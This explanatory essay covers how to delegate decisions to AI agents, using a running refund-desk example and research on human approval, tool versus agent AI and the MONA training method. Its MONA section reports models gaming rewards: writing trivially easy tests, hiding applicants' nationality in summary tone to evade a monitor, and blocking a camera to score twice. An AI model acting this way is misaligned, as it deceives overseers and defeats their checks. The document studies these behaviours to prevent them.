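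The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With only 50 people, that difference could be due to chance.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, since both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly for its side. But the decision was supposed to rest on the analysts' judgment, and much of it depended on a coin flip. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who asks for written reasons with each approval may therefore just get the system's arguments back.

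### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones.

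Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt the agent more often because they supervise it differently. Beginners who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the increase is small.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that people are catching more dangerous actions. In the sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked, since Claude Code required approval by default at the time.

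Whether this is a loss of oversight depends on how good the approvals were and whether the person can still undo a mistake. If people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, they lose very little by no longer approving each one. Programmers can test the result and usually go back to an earlier version of the code, so watching the agent and reviewing its work is probably a better use of their time. At a refund desk, a clerk who interrupts the agent after the money has gone out is too late to prevent the mistake.

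Watching an agent also gets harder as the work gets longer. Among agents that other companies built on Claude, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The agent can help by asking the user questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A question such as "do you want the shared copies deleted too?" gives the user a clearer decision than a line of code with an approve button. But the agent has to detect when it is uncertain, and Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

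Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because the approvals would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but the evidence supports its position on frequent, routine actions. The argument is much weaker for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

### Keeping people for irreversible actions

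In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share holds for an agent that takes 1,000 actions, a person who approves only the irreversible ones would have to review eight. At five minutes each, that would take 40 minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take more than 83 hours.

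Reviewing these actions is also the best use of a person's time. If the automatic check misses a bad edit to a file, the user can restore the old version, but she can't recover a deleted database that has no backup. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on.

Reducing the number of requests isn't enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. If a rare request looks like all the others, the approver may accept it just as quickly, and Skitka's results suggest that adding the word "Verify" won't change that. The approver needs to do something that depends on the facts of the request. For a large refund, the clerk could look up the original order and type in the amount herself, without seeing the desk's figure first.

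Fixed code should decide which actions need a person's approval. If the agent decides, it may not ask for approval in the very cases it has misunderstood.

Suppose 40 of the 400 proposed payments are for $50 or more, and the manager lets the desk make the other 360 without approval. The clerk had been spending 20 hours a month on all 400. In the same time, she could spend ten minutes on each of the 40 large payments and two and a half minutes on each of the desk's 300 refusals, which she didn't see before. A customer who gives up after a refusal won't ask the shop to reverse it, even though it may look easy to reverse.

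The manager can test the clerk's approvals, much as Anthropic tested its testers, by adding a few claims she knows are false and cancelling any resulting payment. If the clerk approves 17 out of 20 false claims, the manager should list those payments as the desk's decisions.

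## Limiting what the search may optimise

If a clerk approves 17 of 20 false claims, the manager needs more than a second look at each payment. She could change what the search decides. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, have proposed several ways to do this. They range from the strictest, which lets the system only give advice, to the loosest, which lets it act but stops its training from rewarding an action for what happens later.

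### Systems that only advise

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, in which he calls Google Maps far more intelligent than he is at planning routes. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

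Karnofsky called such a system a *tool*. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains that action and its likely results to a person, while the agent carries it out. Suppose somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans, curing all diseases and killing everyone. A tool would print both plans, and a person could reject the second.

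*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a task such as translation. A translation service could know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Another service could develop new services, guided by people's goals and by models of what people approve of.

Drexler also addresses the worry that an adviser might manipulate its client. Training that rewards the results the client ends up with favours advice that steers her decision. Training needn't favour such advice if the system only predicts what would happen if she chose each option. For example, a refund desk that is rewarded whenever a customer orders again could gain by exaggerating the customer's honesty to the clerk, but would lose by doing so if it were rewarded for accurate forecasts instead.

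The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents anyway, partly because people are slow. If the clerk accounts for half the time spent on each claim, even infinitely fast software can at most double the number of claims the shop handles. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

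Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. A refund desk that can ask for a photo from another angle can find out which angles expose a fake, while one that only reads files has to learn from whatever customers happened to send.

He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and "good" here means good by the score that the agent maximises. The proof shows that limiting a system to advice can cause a restriction loss, but it doesn't account for specification loss. When the refund desk was free to ask for three photos, its score rose but the shop lost $520.

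Events since then support Gwern on who carries out the work, as programming agents now edit files and run commands, often without a person approving each action. But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed still fixed the order of their agents' steps, and Claude Code's users made most of the planning decisions. That fits Drexler's claim that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

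Advice can still determine much of what people do, as it did for the analysts in Anthropic's farm experiment. Gwern points out that Google Maps changes traffic because so many drivers follow its directions.

### Acting on predicted approval

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*, a system that acts without waiting for permission but still depends on a person's judgment. It estimates how highly an *overseer* would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

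Suppose the refund desk works this way, with the manager as overseer, and a customer has already sent two clear photos of a broken plate. A search that minimises refunds might lead the desk to request a third photo, because some customers will give up. The approval-directed desk would predict that the manager would rate this request badly, so it would issue the refund. The manager doesn't need to have foreseen the trick and written a rule against it, as long as she would object to it if she saw it.

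The desk doesn't need to forecast how a request will affect the shop's finances. Any foresight in the decision comes from the manager, who considers the consequences when she rates the action.

Christiano argued that mistakes in this arrangement do less harm than a wrong goal would. If the manager rates actions carelessly, the desk will do mediocre work, but it won't look for clever ways to achieve something she never wanted. She can also judge new situations as they arise, without writing down a goal that will suit all of them.

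The manager still has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose a customer claims $900 for a dinner service, and the desk estimates a 95% chance that the claim is true. If the manager gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to everything else, paying has an expected rating of 0.95 and refusing has 0.05. Calling a clerk has 0, because with hindsight it is never the best action, so the desk would never call one. If she instead gives −10 for paying a false claim and 0.9 for calling a clerk, paying has an expected rating of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, and the desk calls the clerk.

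The main objection is that the overseer may not understand the action she is rating. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* calls this a serious challenge for approval-directed agents. Several strategies may look equally good to her even though some are bad, and the agent may pick any of them.

For example, the desk might propose refusing 12 claims because small marks in the photos suggest that they all show the same plate. A manager who can't see the marks may rate the refusals badly and let a fraud through, or she may trust the desk's explanation and approve 12 wrong refusals. Christiano's answer was that the overseer must know everything the system knows about the choice. That requirement is reasonable for a desk that has seen a few hundred claims but much harder to meet for one trained on millions.

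### Rewarding steps or results

Developers can also bring human judgment into training by rewarding the steps of a piece of work. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *step reward* depends on how good each step is.

Suppose a model has to work out how many plates a shop has left after buying three boxes of 12 and breaking five. It writes "3 × 12 = 35" and then "35 − 5 = 31". The answer is right because the two mistakes cancel out. An outcome reward gives full marks, while a step reward marks both lines wrong.

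In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school maths problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required step feedback or feedback from a model trained to imitate it. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to choose among many candidate solutions to harder problems, and found that step feedback also led to more correct answers.

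People have to label the steps, though, while a program can check a final answer. Since then, developers who have published their methods for training reasoning models have mostly relied on outcomes. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned mathematics largely from rewards for correct final answers.

Step rewards also have a weakness that more labels won't fix. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps. Training can therefore favour a step that looks slightly worse if it makes a later reward much easier to get.

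### MONA

MONA stands for Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *t* that leads to the highest expected value of

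*r*_t + γ*r*_(t+1) + γ²*r*_(t+2) + …

where *r*_t is the reward at step *t* and γ is the discount factor. In MONA, training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*^I_t + *r*^A_t

Here *r*^I is the immediate reward, and *r*^A is the overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands the purpose of each step when she rates it.

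Suppose the refund desk first writes a summary of a claim's file and then decides the claim. An auditor scores the decision from 0 to 10 but reads only the summary. If the summary leaves out awkward facts, the auditor can't find any mistakes. The manager rates the summary itself, and she slightly dislikes short ones but doesn't know why the desk might write them. The first step has no other reward, and γ is 1.

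| First step | Manager's rating | Auditor's score for the second step | Ordinary return | MONA's reward for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Short summary | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the short summary because 11 is more than 10, while MONA favours the full one because 3 is more than 1. Both use the same ratings and scores, and the manager doesn't have to discover the trick.

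The protection depends on what counts as a step. If the desk writes the summary and decides the claim in a single step, both rewards belong to the same action and the totals are 10 and 11 again. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

### Easy tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have started out too good for training to improve it much.

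Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but far too easy. For instance, if the task was to count something in a list, the model might test only an empty list and then write code that always returned zero. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set it never saw. The model trained with MONA got a lower training score but did better on the separate tests. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

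In an interview with co-author David Lindner, Filan (2025) asked why MONA wouldn't produce easy tests too, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also scored thorough tests somewhat higher, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on the rater scoring the bad strategy slightly lower without understanding it. Lindner thinks a human rater would behave much the same way. That seems plausible for odd-looking tests but less certain for a strategy that looks normal.

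The second setting used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described her debts as low compared with her income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that she had very little money to spare. The monitor rarely flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. The same change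 had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still learned to hide the information during ordinary training. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. A monitor's failure to find anything may therefore be weak evidence that a model isn't using the information, even if nobody has trained the model to avoid the monitor.

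The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the program is supposed to push in only one. But it can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 5 moves and the trick takes 15, they earn 0.95 and 1.85 points.

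Because this game is so simple, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training looked. With MONA's single step and accurate ratings, the program pushed in one box as intended. When training looked further ahead, the program learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the ratings, training had to look further ahead for the program to do the job well, but the program still did so without cheating over a range of lookahead lengths. In one run, the program already blocked the camera at the start, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

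### The overseer's forecast

MONA works only if the ratings aren't based on the later rewards. Suppose that, instead of judging the desk's summaries herself, the manager has a fixed copy of the desk decide each claim and uses the auditor's score as her rating. The short summary now gets 10 and the full one 7, so MONA chooses the short one.

Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen with the loans. They rated each summary by having a fixed model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model in training learned to influence the fixed one through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

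Proposed methods for an overseer to rate a system's actions vary. In the one described as safest, she asks whether the action would help her finish the job herself, but this rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. She could instead judge whether the action will be useful when the system continues the work. If she lets everything play out in the real world and rates the result, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

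Filan argues that an overseer with partial foresight is the dangerous case. If she foresees that an action will lead to a high score, but not the dishonest way of getting it, she will reward the first step of a trick she doesn't understand. If she doesn't foresee the score, she has no reason to reward the action, and if she foresees both the score and the trick, she will object. Lindner considers the dangerous case unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but agrees that it could happen if the overseer relies on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Some traders might spot the trick and bet on a high score, and she would see the price without knowing the reason for it.

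### What MONA gives up

An overseer who can't see the value of a move won't reward it. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say it would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

Filan doubts that this move is the best example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they had seen it. He suggests training a Go program on ratings from a strong amateur-level program and measuring how far it surpasses its rater. The result would give a much better idea of how much performance is lost by limiting the search than arguing about one move would.

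MONA should at least do better than copying an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if each rating equals the reward the expert would go on to collect, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. At every step, it picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position. Lindner similarly finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one.

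How much the lost performance matters depends on the reward. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so ruling out surprising moves only makes the player weaker. In the programming test, the reward was flawed, and the model with the lower score wrote the better code.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They expected developers to be able to detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised more monitoring first. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 wasn't a catastrophe, but it makes me less comfortable relying on developers to catch reward hacking in time.

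### A first attempt with learned ratings

In a real system, people couldn't rate every action during training, so a model would have to learn to imitate their ratings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the camera game. Heath trained one simple model to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of the trick. The action's rating was the first model's prediction minus the second's.

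| Training | Games with the camera trick | Games played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact ratings | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned ratings, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar's team released, so they aren't an independent repeat of the training. In the third row, the program never cheated, but it also failed to do the job in almost nine games out of ten. Heath points out that a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

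His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most versions only once. With longer training, the program might learn the job, or it might learn to exploit mistakes in the learned ratings. The manager would have the same problem if she trained a model to imitate her ratings of the refund desk. She could learn very little from a month without cheating unless the desk was also handling most claims correctly.

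## Choosing where each decision goes and tracing an error to its source

Heath's camera program never cheated in its best run but still failed most of its games, so removing one kind of error can leave a large loss from another. The manager of the refund desk needs to know how far it falls short of its best possible performance, and how much of that shortfall comes from her restrictions, her score or the search.

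Let *U* be the true value of a policy, *R* its proxy score, and *H* the set of policies that the program allows. Four policies matter:

- A has the highest *U* of all policies.
- B has the highest *U* in *H*.
- C has the highest *R* in *H*.
- D is the policy that the search found.

The shortfall is then

*U*(A) − *U*(D) = [*U*(A) − *U*(B)] + [*U*(B) − *U*(C)] + [*U*(C) − *U*(D)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the restriction loss, the specification loss and the search loss. *U*(B) and *U*(C) cancel out, so the equation is an accounting identity that holds for any values.

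The restriction and specification losses can't be negative, because A and B are the best policies in their sets. The search loss can be negative, because C is the best only by the proxy score. With a hand-written policy, *H* has one member, so B, C and D are the same and the whole shortfall, including MiDAS's false fraud findings, is restriction loss.

### Five policies for the refund desk

Suppose the desk could handle small claims in five ways. The values are invented.

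| Policy | *U* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Pay without asking for a photo | 70 | 60 |
| P2: Ask for one photo, then pay | 85 | 75 |
| P3: Ask for one photo, and have a clerk phone the customer if in doubt | 100 | 80 |
| P4: Ask for one photo, and a second if in doubt | 80 | 90 |
| P5: Keep asking for photos until the customer gives up | 20 | 120 |

An open search picks P5 and loses 80. If the manager limits the desk to two photos and no phone calls, only P1, P2 and P4 remain.

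| Policies allowed | Policy found | Restriction loss | Specification loss | Search loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | P5 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| P1, P2, P4 | P4 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| P1, P2, P4, with a weak search that stops at P2 | P2 | 15 | 5 | −5 | 15 |
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | P4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| P1 | P1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The two programs that lead to P4 both lose 20 points, although only one allows phone calls. Allowing the calls removes the 15-point restriction loss, but the search still picks P4, so those 15 points count as specification loss instead.

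The manager therefore can't tell from the size of a term how much she would gain by working on it. Starting from P1, P2 and P4, she gains nothing by only allowing phone calls, 5 by only correcting the score, and 20 by doing both. She could also gain 20 without correcting the score, by allowing phone calls and forbidding second photos, because P3 would then have the highest remaining score.

### The same split in learning theory

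In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split the error of a learning algorithm in almost the same way. The algorithm picks a function from a family by reducing its error on training examples, but people care about its error on future cases. The *approximation error* is how far the best function in the family falls short of the best possible one. The *estimation error* comes from using the training examples in place of all future cases, and the *optimisation error* comes from stopping before the training error reaches its minimum.

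A larger family has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error. Similarly, going from three policies to five at the refund desk cut the restriction loss from 15 to 0 but raised the specification loss from 5 to 80.

Estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but more examples don't correct a flawed score. If the desk's score leaves out the honest customers who give up, scoring a million more claims the same way will still leave them out.

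Bottou and Bousquet also found that the methods that are best at minimising training error don't always do best on future cases. Of the four methods they analysed, the two that adjust the function after each example were the worst at minimising training error. They still gave the best results on future cases when computing time was the limit, because each step took little computation, which left time to learn from more examples.

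*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this three-way split, but measures optimisation error on the training score, where it can't be negative. By that measure, the refund desk's weak search has an optimisation error of 15 points of *R* (90 − 75), even though P2 is better for the shop than P4.

### When a weaker search helps

Researchers have measured negative search loss in machine translation. A translation model gives every possible output a probability, and the software looks for the most probable one. There are too many outputs to list, so the software normally uses *beam search*, which builds the sentence word by word and keeps only the few most promising beginnings.

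Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search that always finds the most probable output, and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a person's translation.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one beginning) | 73.6% | 29.3 |
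| Beam (keeps ten) | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 2.1 |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty one. The model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so every extra word lowers the product. A ten-word translation with a probability of 80% for each word has a probability of about 11% overall, so an empty translation with a probability of 15% would be more probable. With BLEU as a proxy for *U*, beam search had a search loss of 2.1 − 30.3 = −28.2.

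Forbidding empty translations didn't solve the problem, because many outputs were still far too short. On the shorter set of sentences where this was feasible, Stahlberg and Byrne forced every output to have the same length as the human translation. Exact search then scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. Extra search therefore helped once the length restriction removed outputs that the model scored too highly, although a real translation system wouldn't know the right length in advance.

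Language models can show the same pattern when they write several answers and a proxy score picks one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the proxy score kept rising with the number of answers, while the true reward rose at first and then collapsed. It also proves that, for the methods it studies, the expected true reward has at most one peak. It proposes finding that peak using a sample of answers for which both the proxy score and the true reward are known.

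The manager could do this by having a clerk investigate a few hundred old claims properly, then choosing the search budget that gave the best real results. But a gain from weak search would disappear if her supplier sold her a better model that found P4 instead of P2. Correcting the score or ruling out P4 would be a more lasting fix.

### Questions to ask about each decision

The manager has to choose where each decision goes before she has any losses to measure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect who should do it, including its complexity, cost and duration. For the refund desk, five questions cover most of what she needs to know.

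If the designer can foresee the cases, a written rule uses few resources and is easy to read. If she can't, rules will cause restriction loss, and she should leave room for a search or a person to decide. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest using fixed checks in stable conditions and, in uncertain ones, calling in a person as problems arise.

Search is suited to problems where a computer can check the results, such as AlphaEvolve's multiplication method. Open-ended research can't be checked this way, so it needs either a trusted worker or a lot of supervision.

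**Can anyone undo it?** A person's time is best spent on decisions that can't be undone. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, applies the same test to delegation. It should be easy to give a task back to a person, because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more. The shop can give the job of judging broken plates back to a person only if somebody there still knows how to do it.

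**How many decisions arise in a day?** Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can supervise the *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The economic model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) suggests that beyond that number, when time is short, careful checking may become impossible, and workers delegate more or check less. *HAIF* therefore advises teams to budget time for checking and to record how often reviewers accept something wrong.

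**Who knows most about the decision?** Ng (2022) explains in *Machine Learning Yearning* that when examples are scarce, most of a system's knowledge has to come from the parts people build by hand. At the refund desk, the customer sometimes knows the most.

For 1,000 claims a month, or 50 each working day, the answers might lead to this arrangement.

| Decision | Number a day | Main consideration | Where to put it |
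|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an old purchase | 10 | The manager foresaw most cases, but only the customer knows when the box was opened | A rule, with the reason given and a clerk to read replies |
| Judge the damage in a photo | Up to 50 | Nobody can list every kind of damage, but a clerk can check a sample | A model |
| Choose how many photos to ask for | 15 | Customers who give up rarely complain, so the score misses them | A limit in code |
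| Pay less than $50 | 18 | A wrong payment costs little | A search, with a sample checked later |
| Pay $50 or more | 2 | The shop may not get the money back | A clerk |

The answers can conflict. A decision might be impossible to undo and also arise 500 times a day, which is too often for one clerk. I would give most weight to whether anyone can undo it, since the shop can find and repair most other mistakes later. For those 500 decisions, the shop could set a low limit in code and have a person handle only the exceptions, or do without automation until it can hire more clerks.

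Placing decisions one at a time can also miss problems that arise only when decisions are combined. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that a person may have permission to draft a payment and to approve one, even though the organisation forbids the same person from doing both. The refund desk could get round its $50 limit by making two $45 payments on one order, so the code has to check the total paid on each order.

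### Tests for tracing an error

Once the desk is running, the manager can take one bad decision and have a clerk decide the case again from the same file, without seeing what the desk did. If her decision is better but the program doesn't allow it, the manager has found restriction loss.

If the program does allow it, she can compare the proxy scores of the two decisions. Ng calls this comparison the *Optimization Verification test*. His example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the right sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it. If it has an equal or lower score, the scoring is at fault, and a better search won't help.

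The comparison works with any answer better than the system's, even if it isn't the best possible one. Ng also applies it to a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. If a human pilot's smoother landing earns a higher reward than the computer's, the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function does. If repeating the test on 100 errors traces 95 of them to the scoring, improving the search could fix only about five.

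The clerk may also reach the same bad decision as the desk. If she sees only the file on the gravy boat, she will probably refuse it too, but if she also reads the customer's message about Christmas, she may pay. In that case, the desk lacks a fact that it needs. Ng describes a self-driving car in which every part does as well as a person could with the same inputs, but the whole car drives worse than a person. The part that plans the route might never receive the lane markings. This is also restriction loss, because no policy that the program allows can use a fact that the program never receives.

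Other tests change the desk and measure the effect on *R* and *U*. The manager should run them on old claims or in a simulation, because some of the changes will make the desk worse.

| Test | Result | Likely source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search longer | *R* and *U* both rise | Search |
| Search longer | *R* rises and *U* falls | Score |
| Allow more policies | *U* rises | Restriction |
| Allow more policies | *R* rises and *U* falls | Score, whose faults the old limits had contained |
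| Rescore a sample of outputs by hand | The highest-scoring outputs aren't the best ones | Score |

There may still be restriction loss even if *U* doesn't change when the manager allows more policies. When she allowed phone calls, the search still chose P4, so she would have seen no difference. She needs to rate both the option the search chose and some of those it rejected.

If several parts of the refund desk contribute to a decision, replacing their outputs one at a time can show which part caused an error. Ng replaces the first part's output with a perfect one and checks whether the system's final answer becomes correct. If it does, he attributes the error to that part; otherwise, he moves on to the next. At the refund desk, a clerk could correct the model's reading of a photo and rerun the planner.

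The order in which the manager tests the parts can affect the result. If correcting either the photo reading or the planner would have been enough, whichever she tests first will get the blame, so she should also test them in reverse order before spending money on a repair.

### Two published taxonomies

Engineers often have to start with a symptom, such as an error message, and can't yet tell which loss it belongs to. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from public GitHub projects into 65 types, and recorded the cause, the stage of work and the ability involved.

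Their main example is a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have sent back a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. Each cause needs a different repair. They classified 618 of the GitHub failures as coming from the agent, 568 from outside conditions and ten from both.

The loss identity has no separate term for an outage. If the payment service is down and no policy could have paid the customer, the outage lowers *U* for every policy and adds nothing to the shortfall. If the desk should have tried again an hour later, the manager can check, as with any other error, whether the program allowed a retry, whether the score favoured it, and whether the search found it. The identity is more useful than the taxonomy for deciding what to redesign, but less useful for deciding whom to call when something breaks.

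Some early evidence suggests that identifying the cause of a failure helps with repairing it. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures that occurred while agents were carrying out actions, and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 had causes outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten outside it. They fixed four of the other seven in the agent itself. The sample is small, and the classification of causes isn't fully reliable. When a second person independently classified the causes of 150 GitHub failures, agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

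Li and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how common each kind of failure is in working systems. Planning failures made up 8.1% of those in research papers and 0.7% of those on GitHub, a difference that may reflect what people report. Specification loss is probably underrepresented, because a crash produces an error message that somebody can post, while a desk that politely refuses an honest customer does not.

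Armesto and Kolb's taxonomy is closer to the loss identity. They use *undersearch* for failures where the task is clear but the answer is poor, such as code that fails its agreed tests. In *misclosure*, the answer may look good, but the system misunderstood the task, relied on evidence it shouldn't have used, followed the wrong procedure or lacked authority. For example, a travel agent program might find a cheaper flight using an out-of-date company policy. *Overclosure* means the limits are too tight, as when a program asks permission for a trivial, easily reversed action.

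Undersearch corresponds roughly to search loss, and overclosure to restriction loss. Misclosure overlaps with specification loss but also covers whether the system had permission to act. If the desk pays the right customer the right amount when it was authorized only to draft the payment, Armesto and Kolb count that as a failure, but the identity shows a loss only if *U* includes the value of respecting that limit.

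They propose giving the system more time to search and, separately, supplying the missing instruction, evidence, procedure or permission. If the failure persists after more search but disappears when the missing item is supplied, they call it misclosure. This test is sensible for the refund desk, where more search won't establish whether "sort out Mrs Hall's claim" gives the model permission to pay her.

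This is only a proposal, and someone still has to run the experiment on real tasks. Armesto and Kolb report no new data, and both are executives at a company that develops systems of this kind.

### When nobody can measure the true value

The numbers for P1 to P5 are exact because they are invented. At a real desk, nobody knows the best possible policy, so the manager can only find a lower limit on the restriction loss. If she tries phone calls on a sample of claims and gains $7 a claim over the best policy the program allows, the restriction loss is at least $7 a claim, and it might be more if there is a better option she hasn't thought of.

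*U* is also hard to measure for a single policy, because the shop rarely learns whether a refused customer was honest. It could pay a random sample of the claims the desk would have refused and investigate them afterwards, but some customers will lie to the investigator too. BLEU has a similar weakness as a stand-in for *U*, since a good translation may use different words from the reference translation.

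Sometimes the people involved disagree about what *U* should be. The manager might value an honest customer's $30 refund by the future business it protects, while the customer thinks the shop owes her the money whether or not she ever comes back. A policy could then have no specification loss by the manager's measure and a large one by the customer's. The shop can't settle which measure to use by collecting more claims or improving its tests.

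People can still use the identity to organise an argument in such cases. Suppose the manager says the desk needs a better model, and a clerk says the desk should be allowed to phone people. For each of ten disputed claims, they can ask what a good decision would have been, whether the program allowed it and how it would have scored. They may not agree on a single number, but they can find out whether a better model could have changed any of the ten decisions.

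## Who answers for a decision

The manager and the clerk may agree that a flawed score cost an honest customer $40, but she still has to ask somebody for her money. She may also want to know why the desk turned her down and whose fault it was. The answers can involve different people, even for a single refund.

### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

Suppose a shop clerk enters a refusal of a $40 refund because a rule the manager wrote carelessly requires it. The clerk helped cause the refusal, the manager is to blame, and the shop owes the customer $40. If the rule relied on a supplier's fraud rating, perhaps only the supplier can explain the rating.

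The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes moral responsibility as intertwined with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality, and notes that philosophers still disagree about what sets it apart. People use the word "responsible" for all of these, so two people can argue about who was responsible for a bad refund while meaning different things.

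*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it and were at fault. Nobody blames a bullet for the death it helps to cause. Somebody who injures an attacker in self-defence also causes harm, but may have done nothing wrong.

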